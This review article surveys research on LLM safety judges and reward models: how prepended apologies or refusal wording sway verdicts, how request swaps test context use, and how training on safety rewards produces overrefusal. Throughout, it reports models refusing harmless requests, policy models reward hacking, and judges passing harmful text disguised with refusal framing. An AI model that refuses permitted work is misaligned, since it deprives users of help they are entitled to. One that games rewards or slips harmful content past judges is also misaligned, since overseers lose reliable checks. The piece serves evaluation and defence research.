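In the win-rate test, which is closer to ordinary use, the judge compared responses from two language models, and the researchers calculated how often it preferred each model. They then added the apology to all of one model's responses and recalculated the rate. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences shifted by 15 points and GPT-4o's by 13, while Command R's shifted by 8 points in the opposite direction. Command R Plus and Mistral Large shifted by only 1 point. Changing the order of the two responses sometimes had a larger effect, up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

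A 15-point shift could still reverse a close comparison between two models and lead someone who trusted the judge to choose the less safe one. But the researchers didn't restrict these tests to harmful responses, so unlike a guard's wrong label, a wrong preference is not always a missed harm.

Agreement with people was a poor predictor of a judge's robustness to the apology. Llama 3 70B agreed with the human verdicts 71% of the time, the highest rate of any single judge, yet scored 66 on the tie test. Command R Plus tied for the lowest agreement, at 62%, and was the most robust. This can happen because a judge can agree with people just by looking for apologies, if most safe responses in the test set contain them.

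*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a similar gap. Safety judges generally agree closely with people on fixed test sets, but they did only slightly better than chance on average on 6,442 human-verified examples from evaluations in which someone was trying to get harmful output from a model.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried juries, in which several judges vote and the majority wins. The most robust jury combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which they chose partly because the last two had opposite biases about the order of responses, and opposite biases can cancel out. The jury still favoured apologies, as one would expect, since Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B both favour them and can outvote Command R Plus.

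### Newer judges

All 11 of those judges date from 2024 or earlier. In a June 2026 study, Goldfarb-Tarrant and a different group of researchers tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges use new information and follow changed safety rules, which differs from testing whether an apology sways them.

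*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, September 2026) reported a closer retest. The researchers put a refusal in front of each of 300 harmful responses from a public collection and calculated how many of a judge's correct verdicts changed from harmful to harmless. To measure noise, they also gave most of the judges the same unaltered text three times and recorded how often the verdicts disagreed.

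The judges differed widely in how often added refusal wording changed their correct verdicts. GPT-4o mini changed 19.9% of them, compared with noise of 0.5%, and Llama Guard 4 changed 8.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.4%, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open guard model from OpenAI, changed 0.3%. DeepSeek's chat model changed 3.5%, but it disagreed with itself on 4.8% of unaltered responses, so that result means little. When the researchers scored each altered response three times and took the majority verdict, GPT-4o mini's rate fell only to 18.2%, so noise explains little of it.

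Claude 3 Haiku strongly preferred apologies in the 2025 tests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly reacted in this one, but the first study asked for a comparison and the second for a label, so the results don't measure progress between the two models. Zhou and colleagues also used small or mid-sized general-purpose judges, not the strongest available. Their inserted text both refused the harmful material and presented it as hypothetical. They didn't test these two elements separately, so refusal wording alone may have had a smaller effect.

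Much of GPT-4o mini's problem came from its instructions. The original ones already included a warning that a response can refuse and then provide harmful detail, and a rule to count such a response as unsafe. With shorter instructions to ignore tone and framing and grade only whether specific, usable harmful content was present, the model changed 1.7% of its verdicts instead of 19.9%. This fits Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's suggestion that judges might do better with narrow questions about what a response contains than with a general question about safety.

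*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic apologise less when they refuse. Guards trained on these models' refusals may rely less on apologies as a sign of safety, but they could learn to rely on whatever phrasing replaces the apologies.

Other changes in wording can also mislead a judge. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses in different styles, which barely changed how a human annotator labelled them. One style increased WildGuard's miss rate on harmful responses by 12 percentage points and another judge's by 24. WildGuard's trouble with refusals may therefore be part of a more general reliance on how harmful text usually looks.

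These results all concern harmful text that judges passed or preferred. Zhou and colleagues also tested the opposite error by adding alarming or compliant-sounding text to 300 genuine refusals. After one of the three additions, a crude baseline that only searched for refusal phrases marked as unsafe every refusal it had previously passed. No judge based on a language model changed more than 2.3% of its correct verdicts for any of the additions.

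That is mildly reassuring about false alarms, but it provides little evidence about overrefusal. The 300 refusals all responded to harmful requests, so wrongly flagging one would not deprive anyone of a useful answer. The test also involved no training, so it can't show whether a judge that rates refusals too favorably would make a policy model refuse harmless requests.

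## Tests that change the request or use alarming words

Unlike adding a refusal, a swap test changes the request and keeps the response the same. Researchers have run such tests mostly on reward models, and the results seem to conflict. In one experiment, changing the request hardly affected how strongly a reward model preferred one response to another. In a later one, scores dropped sharply when responses were paired with the wrong requests. The results conflict partly because the first experiment measured the preference between two responses, while the second measured the scores of individual responses.

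### Preferences that survive a new request

Mao and colleagues' finding that score gaps persist under random requests comes from one reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, and from response pairs in its own training data. Training had already pushed the scores of those responses apart, so the gaps may have depended less on the request than they would for new responses.

To measure how much of a gap depends on the request, Mao and colleagues look for the number g that satisfies

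E[σ(gap(x) − g)] = 1/2

Here gap(x) is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's under request x, σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and the average is over the requests that might have produced those two responses. The number g is the part of the gap that doesn't depend on the request, and gap(x) − g is the part that does. Because the average always falls as g rises, a simple search can find g without training a second model.

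Suppose two requests are equally likely. If the gap is 3 under both, g is 3 and the request makes no difference. If the gap is 3 under one and −3 under the other, g is 0 and the preference depends entirely on the request. If the gaps are 4 and 0, g is 2, so half of the larger gap does not depend on the request.

The weights are harder to justify. Ideally, each request's weight would reflect how likely it was to produce the two responses. A developer can calculate that likelihood if the responses came from a model whose probabilities are available. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the original request a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among randomly chosen requests. The choice of weight can change g a lot. In the last example, raising the weight of the request with the gap of 4 from 50% to 90% would raise g from 2 to about 3.8. The split is therefore better for comparing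 pairs within a dataset than for estimating what fraction of a judge's preferences does not depend on the request.

It also assumes that the two parts add up to the score, which may not be true of every reward model. For this reason, Mao and colleagues use the request-free part to decide which examples to train on, and don't use the request-dependent part as a score on its own.

### Postponing pairs with a large request-free gap

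Their training method calculates g for each sampled pair using the current reward model. Pairs with g below a threshold go into the next training batch. The others go back into the dataset and may be used later, though each pair can go back only a limited number of times. At each training step, a clustering algorithm separates the smaller values of g from the larger ones, and the threshold follows a moving average of the boundary between the two groups.

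A negative g means that the reward model scores the rejected response higher regardless of the request, so training on that pair corrects an existing bias. If g is large and positive, the model already scores the preferred response higher for reasons unrelated to the request, and more training on that pair would either have little effect or strengthen this shortcut.

Mao and colleagues first tried this on data deliberately skewed so that the preferred response was the longer one in 80% of pairs. With ordinary training, a small Llama model quickly learned to favour length. With postponement, the shorter preferred responses appeared more often in the training batches, and plots of the two parts showed that the model's preferences depended more on the request. Accuracy on the safety portion of the original RewardBench rose from 36.4% to 45.1%, which is still worse than guessing. The method therefore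 reduced the damage from poor data but did not produce a usable safety judge.

The results were better with 300,000 pairs from a larger public collection. They compared ordinary training, postponement, and RRM, the method of Liu and colleagues, which adds artificial pairs to make artifacts less predictive:

| Base model | Training method | RewardBench safety | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
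| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B | RRM | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 8B | Postponement | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B | Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B | RRM | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B | Postponement | 0.69 | 0.75 |

These are averages over three training runs, and the gains are large compared with the differences between runs, which suggests that postponement helps reward models judge new pairs. But the safety score combines pairs in which the better response is a refusal with pairs in which it is a helpful answer, so a higher score could mean fewer false alarms, fewer missed harms or both. A language model trained with the improved scores also did better on two general benchmarks, but neither measured overrefusal or harmful answers.

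### Reward models that notice the wrong request

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found that the request had a much stronger effect. They scored responses from HelpSteer2, a public collection that people rated for helpfulness, under each response's own request and under four others chosen at random. For six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the wrong requests lowered the score by an average of 1.09 to 3.65 standard deviations, depending on the model. Responses scored highest under their own request in 88% to 99% of cases, compared with the 20% expected by chance if a judge ignored requests.

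They also split the scores statistically into the effects of the response, the request, and whether the two belonged together. This match had the largest effect, 4 to 18 times that of the response. It would have no effect on the scores of a judge that completely ignored the request.

The penalty came from the mismatch, not from some requests attracting higher scores whatever the answer. When the researchers replaced every response with the same polite, generic reply, the original request beat the four random ones in only 19% to 21% of cases.

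In another of their diagnostics, differences between requests accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores on HelpSteer2, but almost none of the variation in the human ratings. Scores still clustered by original request when the researchers replaced every request with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond", so the clustering doesn't show that the models rely on the request. Answers to the same question resemble each other, so a judge can score them similarly without seeing the question.

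The fixed instruction did make the scores less useful. On HelpSteer, the earlier version of the collection, the correlation between a request's average score and its average human rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. The models had been using the request to assess quality, although the amount of clustering was a poor indicator of this.

The penalty for a wrong request also depends on how the input is formatted. Removing the end-of-text marker reduced the penalty by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five models that use one. A tester who formats the input incorrectly could therefore wrongly conclude that a judge ignores the request.

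### Why the two results differ

Suppose two responses score 5 and 3 under their own request, and −4 and −6 under a random one. Both scores fall by 9, but the gap between them is still 2. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski would record a large effect of the request, and Mao and colleagues would record none. A reward model could produce these scores if it penalised both responses for being off-topic but still scored the better-written one higher.

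The measure that matters depends on how a developer uses the judge. A filter with a fixed threshold uses the absolute score. When a policy model learns from the scores, the gap between responses matters more, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a request doesn't change the ideal policy. A judge could therefore detect every mismatched answer and still give the policy model a training signal that depends little on the request.

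That explains only part of the disagreement, because the gaps also shrank in most of the models Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested. They estimated how much higher a reward model scored the better-rated of several responses to the same request. Under the original requests on HelpSteer, a response that people rated one standard deviation higher scored 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations higher. Under random requests, the difference was between −0.22 and 0.26, and three of the six models gave higher scores to the worse-rated responses. Perhaps a detailed, helpful answer is more obviously off-topic under the wrong request than a vague one.

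The models also differ. On HelpSteer2, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM kept about three quarters of its preference for better-rated responses when they were paired with random requests, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 kept almost none. The Tulu model would look fairly request-blind in a test of gaps, and it also had the smallest penalty for a wrong request. Mao and colleagues' single model may be closer to the Tulu model, or its familiarity with the test pairs may have kept its gaps stable.

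The training objective may matter too. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small Qwen models on the same HelpSteer2 pairs in different ways. At 1.7 billion parameters, models trained to predict the human ratings scored responses about 2.8 standard deviations lower when they were paired with the wrong request. For models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, the drop was about 2.0. The researchers tuned the two methods separately, so the loss may not explain the whole difference. The Bradley–Terry loss, which is the standard one, allows a judge to ignore the request, but the models trained with it still clearly penalized mismatched responses.

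Xu and colleagues tested their reward models on mathematics by removing, truncating and shuffling the questions. The models ranked solutions much the same without the question. A worked solution usually repeats the question's numbers and shows what it is trying to find, so a judge can check whether the steps fit together even without the question. That would make mathematics a poor guide to short, ambiguous replies such as "I think so".

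### Small changes to the request

Replacing the request with a random one usually makes the response irrelevant, and irrelevance is easier to notice than harm. The requests that matter most for safety often differ only slightly. For example, questions about killing a Python program and killing a person share most of their words, but a judge needs to treat them very differently.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's results suggest that reward models are less sensitive to small changes in the request. Replacing a request with a narrower question on the same subject produced an average penalty of 0.70 to 1.29 standard deviations, compared with 1.30 to 3.83 for random requests in the same sample. Responses scored higher with the original request than with the narrower one in only 69% to 79% of cases. The smaller penalty is partly reasonable, since an answer to a broad question may also answer a narrower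 one. The test used helpfulness ratings, so it can't show whether the models would detect a small change that made a response dangerous.

*RMGAP* tests a different kind of small change to the request. Each item has four responses and four requests, and each request is written to suit one of the responses. In one safety item, all the responses define armed robbery. One request asks for a precise legal definition, which suits a short, formal response. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits a longer, casual one.

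Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest safety score in the main comparison, getting 73.24% of pairs right. It picked the best of the four responses 53.38% of the time.

Three reward models appear both in this comparison and in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's swap test:

| Reward model | Own request beats four random ones | *RMGAP* safety, pairs right | *RMGAP* safety, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
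| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 99% | 73.24% | 53.38% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 99% | 69.37% | 48.39% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 88% | 63.93% | 41.33% |
| A judge blind to the request | 20% | 50% | 25% |

The models almost always recognise which request a response belongs to, but they are much less reliable when every response is on topic and which one is best depends on the request. The second task is probably closer to a safety judge's, although style matters much less than harm.

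*RMGAP* also tests whether a judge ranks responses the same way when a request is paraphrased. Each request has two paraphrases, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranked the four safety responses in the same order under all three wordings in only 56.64% of cases. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiment, paraphrases accounted for just 3% of the variation in the same model's scores. Both results can be true because a slight change in score can reverse the order of two responses that were already close. Some changes in a swap test will therefore be noise, and testers need paraphrases as a control.

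The name of *RMGAP*'s safety category could mislead readers. Its requests come from FalseReject, a dataset about overrefusal, and from the harmless half of XSTest, so they sound alarming but deserve an answer. The researchers also filtered out responses with standard refusal phrases. A reward model could therefore score perfectly and still prefer refusals to helpful answers, or harmful answers to refusals.

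Refusals are a particular problem for swap tests based on relevance. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" is never off-topic, so a judge that only notices irrelevance would score it similarly after a dangerous request and a harmless one. Neither Mao and colleagues, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, nor *RMGAP* swaps a dangerous request for a harmless one and checks whether the verdict on harm changes correctly. Their results suggest that most reward models don't ignore the request completely, but they don't show how well judges use it when deciding whether a response is harmful.

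### Alarming words in harmless answers

Pandit and colleagues studied how the cost model from Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF judges harm. They argue that it reacts to keywords and therefore flags harmless responses containing words such as "dangerous" and passes harmful ones that avoid such words.

They introduce the claim with two examples. In the first, a user writing a book asks how a character could realistically pick a basic lock. The response says that this isn't possible without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. The cost model scored this response 0.80, and any score above zero counts as harmful. The second example is the refusal to help someone get confidential government records, which scored 0.70.

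Both scores are clear errors, but not extreme ones. These costs have no upper limit, so 0.80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of harm. If the scores are unscaled costs, the logistic function that Dai and colleagues used to train on harm labels would turn them into probabilities of about 69% and 67%.

Two examples also can't show how often the cost model makes this mistake. Both are false alarms, so they don't show whether harmful responses pass because they avoid certain words. Pandit and colleagues refer to more examples in their appendices. They also report that their own judge was about eight times as efficient at identifying unsafe responses on a benchmark they built. That suggests the older judge missed many harms, but it doesn't show that mild vocabulary was the reason.

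Even the two false alarms have another possible explanation. Both requests sound suspicious, so a judge that relied too heavily on the request could have flagged the responses whatever words they used. Replacing the alarming words in each response with neutral ones, without changing the meaning or the request, would test the keyword explanation. If the score fell below zero, the words would be the likely cause. Placing the original response after an innocuous request would test the other explanation.

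### How ranking can push a harmless answer over the line

Pandit and colleagues describe another fault in the cost model that could cause the same errors. Besides learning from the harm labels, the model is trained on pairs of responses to give the more harmful one a higher score, even when both are harmless.

The number of comparisons can grow much faster than the number of labels. A request with k responses has k labels but up to k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so five responses can have ten comparisons. Pandit and colleagues give an example with five responses in which the comparisons push a harmless response into the harmful range.

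For example, suppose all five responses are harmless, all start with a cost of zero, and labels and comparisons count equally. When two responses have equal costs, comparing them pushes the worse one's cost up with a force of 0.5. The worst of the five loses four comparisons, for a total upward force of 2. Its harmless label pushes its cost down with a force of 0.5, leaving a net upward force of 1.5, so its cost initially rises above zero.

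However, the conflict between the labels and the comparisons need not last. Cost scores of −50, −40, −30, −20 and −10 are all below zero and would put the responses in the right order, with a total loss of only about 0.0002. The error would remain if training stopped early or if something else kept the scores from spreading out that far. Pandit and colleagues call the problem structural and say it gets worse as the dataset grows, but that seems too strong unless something limits the spread of the scores.

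The effect also depends on how many comparisons each response appears in. With only two responses, the comparison and the label initially push the worse one equally hard in opposite directions, so they cancel out. This fault is different from context-blindness because it could give a harmless response a positive cost even if the judge understood the request perfectly and ignored alarming words.

To fix this, Pandit and colleagues drop the comparisons and train a classifier on harm labels alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, their judge scored the lock-picking answer at 0.05 and the refusal at 0.35, correctly classing both as safe. The refusal's score is noticeably higher, so the alarming content may still have had some influence. They report that the judge's verdicts matched human safety verdicts about 92% of the time. They changed the training data as well as the loss, so the improvement can't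 be credited to removing the comparisons alone.

Their labels are also limited because they disregard the user's intent, which the researchers leave to future work. The new judge can learn from such labels that a refusal containing the word "dangerous" is harmless, but not that the same information might be acceptable in answer to one request and harmful in answer to another.

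## What training experiments show

Training experiments change the safety signal and measure how the trained model behaves. They can show what a policy model learns from a judge's wrong verdicts, whereas tests of the judge only show which verdicts are wrong. The experiments leave little doubt that the signal affects both overrefusal and harmful answers. It is harder to tell how much of the effect comes from judges that ignore the request, because models also learn to overrefuse from signals without this fault.

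### Rewarding safety alone

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, only on harmful requests. The model received a reward of 1 if the guard model Qwen3Guard labelled both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. On a test set of 2,000 harmful requests and 210 benign ones, its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. If that rate covers all 2,210 requests, the model must have refused at least 130 or so of the benign ones, even if it also refused every harmful one.

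The guard received the requests along with the responses, and it could have judged every response correctly. Refusing to explain how to stop a Python program harms nobody, so a perfect judge of harm would also give that refusal the highest score. The overrefusal came from a reward that did not account for the downside of refusing. When the researchers added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusals, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%, but the share of responses that a separate judge rated safe also fell, from 99.7% to 86.5%.

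*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) also reports that a model trained with a safety reward on only harmful requests began refusing by default, even when requests were harmless. Adding ambiguous requests to the training data reduced the refusals.

*Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) trained a model to decide which instructions in outside data to follow, and tested removing parts of the reward one at a time. The model refused too much without the reward for following benign instructions, and complied too much without the reward for rejecting harmful ones.

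A safety signal can therefore cause either error because of what it rewards, however well the judge weighs the request.

### Interpreting the request once

Lyu and Rahmani (2026) tested the question more directly in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*. They changed how the judge interpreted each request and kept the responses the same.

The judge is a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, that labels each request and response. For the request, it records the topic, whether the user frames it as study, history or fiction, and whether the user asks for a specific method or a list of steps. For the response, it records whether the response refuses, gives real information, adds caveats or points to sources of help. Eight fixed rules then turn these labels into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified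 refusal and harmful compliance. The response with the better verdict becomes the preferred one in its pair.

In an earlier version, the judge wrote a separate description of the request for each response. The two descriptions of the same request differed in 291 of 481 pairs, and in 187 they gave different topics. For example, the judge might classify a student's chemistry question as a request for instructions when it is paired with a detailed answer, which would make the answer harmful compliance. It might classify the same question as ordinary study when it is paired with a refusal, which would make the refusal unjustified. Because unjustified refusal ranks above harmful compliance, training would then favour refusing a question that the judge had described as legitimate.

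No single reading of a request can produce that pair of verdicts under the eight rules, yet it occurred in 104 of the 1,247 pairs from which Lyu and Rahmani selected their data. They excluded all 104 because they kept only combinations of verdicts that a second judge had also produced. The experiment therefore left out some of the pairs most likely to teach a model to refuse needlessly, and it may understate the harm from inconsistent readings.

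In the new version, the judge describes each request once, without seeing any response, and every response to that request shares the description. This gave 465 usable pairs, of which 400 kept the preference from the earlier labels and 65 reversed it.

Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma 4 12B on each set of labels with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They repeated each run with five random seeds. They then tested the models on 1,319 harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones and on 655 toxic requests, and identified refusals by their wording.

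With the shared readings, the model refused 40.82% of the harmless requests, 2.99 percentage points less than with the earlier labels (95% interval 1.82 to 4.15). It refused 0.24 points more of the toxic requests, but the interval included zero (−0.04 to 0.53), so the experiment detected no change.

With the new labels, the model was rewarded for refusing slightly more often overall, yet it refused fewer harmless requests. Among the pairs that could reverse, the earlier labels had preferred a refusal to an answer in at most 31, so at least 34 of the 65 reversals must have been from an answer to a refusal. A plausible explanation is that the new labels matched refusals to requests more sensibly.

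Lyu and Rahmani acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing one reading. The new version also used different instructions and asked the judge to do less at once, which could have changed its readings. Of the 65 reversed preferences, 59 came from pairs in which the earlier readings had disagreed. In the other six, the earlier readings agreed, so the new instructions must have caused those reversals.

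A shared reading can also be consistently wrong. Lyu and Rahmani compared the judge's descriptions of 200 requests with the most common answer from six human raters. On whether a request asked for a list of steps, the judge matched the raters in 76% of the cases that could be scored. In all 43 errors, the judge labeled the request as asking for steps when the raters did not, which could make a harmless question look dangerous.

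They also asked the same language model for a direct verdict, without the form. On the 443 pairs where this gave a preference, training with shared readings led to 5.11 points fewer refusals of harmless requests than training with the direct verdicts. The earlier form-based labels beat the direct verdicts by only 0.97 points. Most of the gain therefore came with the change in how the judge read the request, and little from using a form and rules. However, the 443 pairs were drawn from those the form-based judge had selected, which may have put the direct judge at a disadvantage.

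The study was exploratory, with one policy model and a small dataset, and its intervals mostly reflect variation between random seeds. The effect was also modest. Gemma refused 45.19% of the harmless requests before any of this training, and even the best set of labels left most of that overrefusal in place. The researchers counted refusals, not harmful content, so the results on toxic requests measure missed harms only indirectly.

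### Experiments that change more than the request

A search found no experiment that varied only whether the judge received the request and then measured both overrefusal and missed harms in the trained model. Several studies come close, but each also varied something else.

*Don't Walk the Line* trains models for use with an output filter. Its standard method rewards responses that the filter can classify confidently, whether as safe or unsafe. In a variant, the researchers also used information about the request to set the reward. A second classifier first labelled the request. If it labelled the request unsafe, the policy model received a higher reward for responses that looked more harmful, on the theory that the filter would catch them easily.

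Helpfulness fell in all four models, and harmfulness rose in three and stayed level in the fourth. The filter missed some of the harmful responses that the reward encouraged, and it blocked more responses overall. This is a reason for caution about how a reward uses the request, but it isn't evidence that judges do better without seeing the request. A reward that encourages harmful answers to harmful requests could easily do damage even if it classified every request correctly.

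The same researchers also trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B, with three different guards. With Llama Guard 2, the largest, the model's helpfulness barely changed, from 2.72 before training to 2.75 after. It fell from 2.99 to 2.10 with the much smaller ShieldGemma 2B, and from 3.02 to 2.71 with a tiny toxicity classifier from IBM. All three guards reduced harmfulness. The choice of guard clearly mattered, but the guards differed in size, training and probably their definitions of harm, and each also served as the filter during testing. Any of these could explain the losses in helpfulness.

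Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied models that must decide whether to answer or refuse questions paired with images. One reward depended only on the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. Another also depended on whether the response contained keywords from a reference answer, so it carried some information about the right response to each question. The researchers then used a larger model to judge how often the trained models had earned rewards without doing the task properly, known as reward hacking.

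The better-informed reward cut the rate of reward hacking from 42.6% to 25.5% in the smallest model and from 18.3% to 11.9% in the largest. But it also gave refusals less of an advantage, so the improvement may not have come from the extra information. The hacking rate also combines needless refusals with other failures, such as inventing details of an image, and doesn't separately measure how often the models gave harmful answers.

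Adding still more information, through a third reward that checked for keywords describing the image, raised the hacking rate by 2.2 to 3.4 points across all four model sizes. A response could pass that check by naming objects without describing them correctly. On a chart-reading task, using a language model to check the meaning of the description reduced hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. So extra context may help only if the judge can assess it reliably.

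*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to use tools over several steps, with a judge that compared two attempts at a task. Replacing it with a judge that labelled each attempt as appropriate or inappropriate on its own made results worse on both harmful and benign tasks. The model refused 79% of harmful tasks instead of 87%, and its score on benign tasks fell from 0.61 to 0.54.

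Those results fit the idea that a less informative signal can increase both errors. But a lower score on benign tasks may mean clumsier work rather than more refusals. The experiment also changed how the judge compared attempts, not whether it received the request. The version with the second judge was trained only once.

### Refusals learned from harmless wording

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied how a model can learn to overrefuse without any judge, as Kumarage and colleagues' Mistral model did. They suggest that a model learning to refuse a harmful request also learns to associate refusal with the harmless parts of that request, which they call refusal triggers.

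To find the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harmful intent while keeping as much of the rest as possible. For example, a request about stealing documents from an office filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. If GPT-4o wouldn't answer the rewritten request, they repeated the rewriting. This produced matched pairs of similarly worded requests in which only the original was harmful.

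They then trained models to refuse the original harmful requests, using the loss

L = α Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(benign request, answer)

Here ℓ measures how poorly the model reproduces the desired response, and α sets the weight given to refusals. At α = 1, the model trains only on refusals. At lower values, it also trains on answers to benign requests, which at first came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions.

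A version of Llama 3 with little safety training initially refused 3.63% of the rewritten requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused 100%. When the training also included the general benign data, with α set to 0.2, it still refused 71.37%.

Xue and colleagues also tested versions that moved further from the original wording. The mixed-data model refused 71.37% of the rewritten requests, 70.56% of close paraphrases, 64.26% of versions that could drop one detail, and 45.38% of much looser versions. This supports the idea that models refuse requests more often when they resemble the harmful training requests. The refusal-only model provides weaker support, because it refused 96.39% of even the loosest versions and had probably learned to refuse almost anything.

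Some of the pattern may also reflect how risky the requests sounded rather than how closely they resembled particular training examples. The looser versions may simply have seemed less suspicious. Even before the experiment, a version of Llama 2 that already had safety training refused 22.18% of the rewritten requests but only 3.21% of the loosest versions.

To weaken the triggers, the researchers replaced the general benign data with 248 examples based on the rewritten requests, paired with helpful answers. The general data had contained about 22,000 examples. The results for Llama 3 were:

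| Test | Before training | With general benign data | With matched benign data |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, refused | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Database questions, refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| General dialogue, refused | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| OR-Bench's hard harmless requests, refused | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| SORRY-Bench's harmful requests, not refused | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |

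The matched examples reduced refusals far more effectively than the general ones, although there were about 90 times fewer of them. This fits the earlier argument that contrasting pairs force a model to learn what distinguishes harmful requests. When benign requests are about unrelated subjects, a model can separate them from harmful ones by subject alone. When the researchers instead used the looser versions as benign training data, refusals on general dialogue rose back to 55–60%.

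But compliance with the harmful SORRY-Bench requests rose from 1.36% to 7.95%, so the new data probably made the model more willing to answer in general, as well as better at telling requests apart. On every benign test, the model still refused more harmless requests than it had before safety training. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by looking for standard phrases, so some of the 7.95% may have been harmless replies that didn't use those phrases.

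The near-total refusal of school mathematics is too extreme to be a good guide to ordinary safety training. When the researchers trained the same Llama 3 model by reinforcement learning, in which a rule-based reward scores the model's own responses, it refused none of the mathematics questions, even with the general benign data, but it refused 98.48% of OR-Bench's hard requests. Reinforcement learning may therefore spread refusal less widely than imitation does, but still spread it to requests that sound dangerous.

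With reinforcement learning, the matched data cut the OR-Bench figure to 57.09% but raised compliance with harmful SORRY-Bench requests from 8.22% to 25.33%, a much larger loss of safety than with imitation. This result is more worrying for anyone hoping to reduce overrefusal just by adding matched requests, because reinforcement learning is where safety judges usually supply the reward.

In the imitation experiments, the training labels correctly paired harmful requests with refusals and benign requests with answers, and there was no safety judge to misread a request. The policy model still became partly context-blind, by treating the harmless wording around harmful requests as a reason to refuse.

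### Overrefusal despite correct labels

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* that adding difficult harmless requests, correctly labelled, to the training data only partly solves this problem. They trained three older models on 200 harmful requests paired with refusals, and on 200 clearly benign and 100 borderline requests paired with answers. The borderline requests sounded risky but were harmless. GPT-4o wrote the training responses, and GPT-5.1 graded the trained models.

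| Model | OR-Bench's hard requests answered, before | After ordinary training | After the modified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Llama 2 7B | 26% | 66% | 77% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20% | 59% | 73% |

After ordinary training, all three models still failed to answer at least a third of these harmless requests, and Gemma answered fewer than before. However, Gemma improved from 70% to 81% on XSTest, so correct labels may help models handle some kinds of borderline requests but not others.

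Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to how training updates combine. Refusals tend to resemble each other, so learning to refuse different harmful requests changes the model's parameters in similar directions, and those changes accumulate. Answers to harmless requests vary much more, so their updates reinforce each other less.

For a borderline request x, let m measure how strongly the model prefers a refusal to the correct answer:

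m = log π(refusal | x) − log π(answer | x)

Suppose the model takes one small training step of size η on a batch of harmful requests, whose average gradient is G. The change in m is then approximately

η (g_refuse − g_answer) · G

g_refuse is the gradient from training the model to refuse the borderline request, and g_answer is the gradient from training it to answer. If G is closer in direction to g_refuse than to g_answer, the model becomes more likely to refuse the borderline request, even though every label in the batch is correct. In Llama 2 7B, gradients from harmful requests were more similar to g_refuse than to g_answer.

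The formula shows how learning correct refusals can work against learning correct answers. But it describes only a single small training step, and training on the borderline requests themselves pushes the model toward answering, so the model need not end up refusing them.

The modified training removes the part of the updates from borderline requests that lies along the main directions shared by the updates from harmful requests. It also trains the model to represent harmful and borderline requests differently. For Llama 2 7B, the first change alone raised the OR-Bench result from 66% to 72%, the second alone to 69%, and both together to 77%.

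Safety scores stayed the same or rose slightly compared with ordinary training, so the models became more willing to answer borderline requests without obviously becoming more willing to answer harmful ones. This is evidence that safety did not require all of the overrefusal. Still, the modified models left 23–30% of OR-Bench's hard requests unanswered. The newest of the three models dates from early 2024, so the method may work differently on current ones.

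Better labels from a judge may not be enough to prevent overrefusal. Even if the judge were perfect, a policy model could still overrefuse because of how it learned from the judge's preferences. Developers who compare only the judge's error rate with the policy model's refusal rate would miss this, and could blame the judge for a problem in training.

### How models represent refusal and harmfulness

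Studies of models' internal activity suggest another way refusals could spread to harmless requests. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal depended largely on one pattern of internal activity, a single direction in a model's activation space. Suppressing that pattern made models refuse fewer harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) revised this account. It examined 11 kinds of refusal and related behaviour in three models, including refusing harmful requests, saying that a task was beyond the model's abilities, and saying that a request was too vague. The patterns differed considerably between categories, so no single direction covered all of them.

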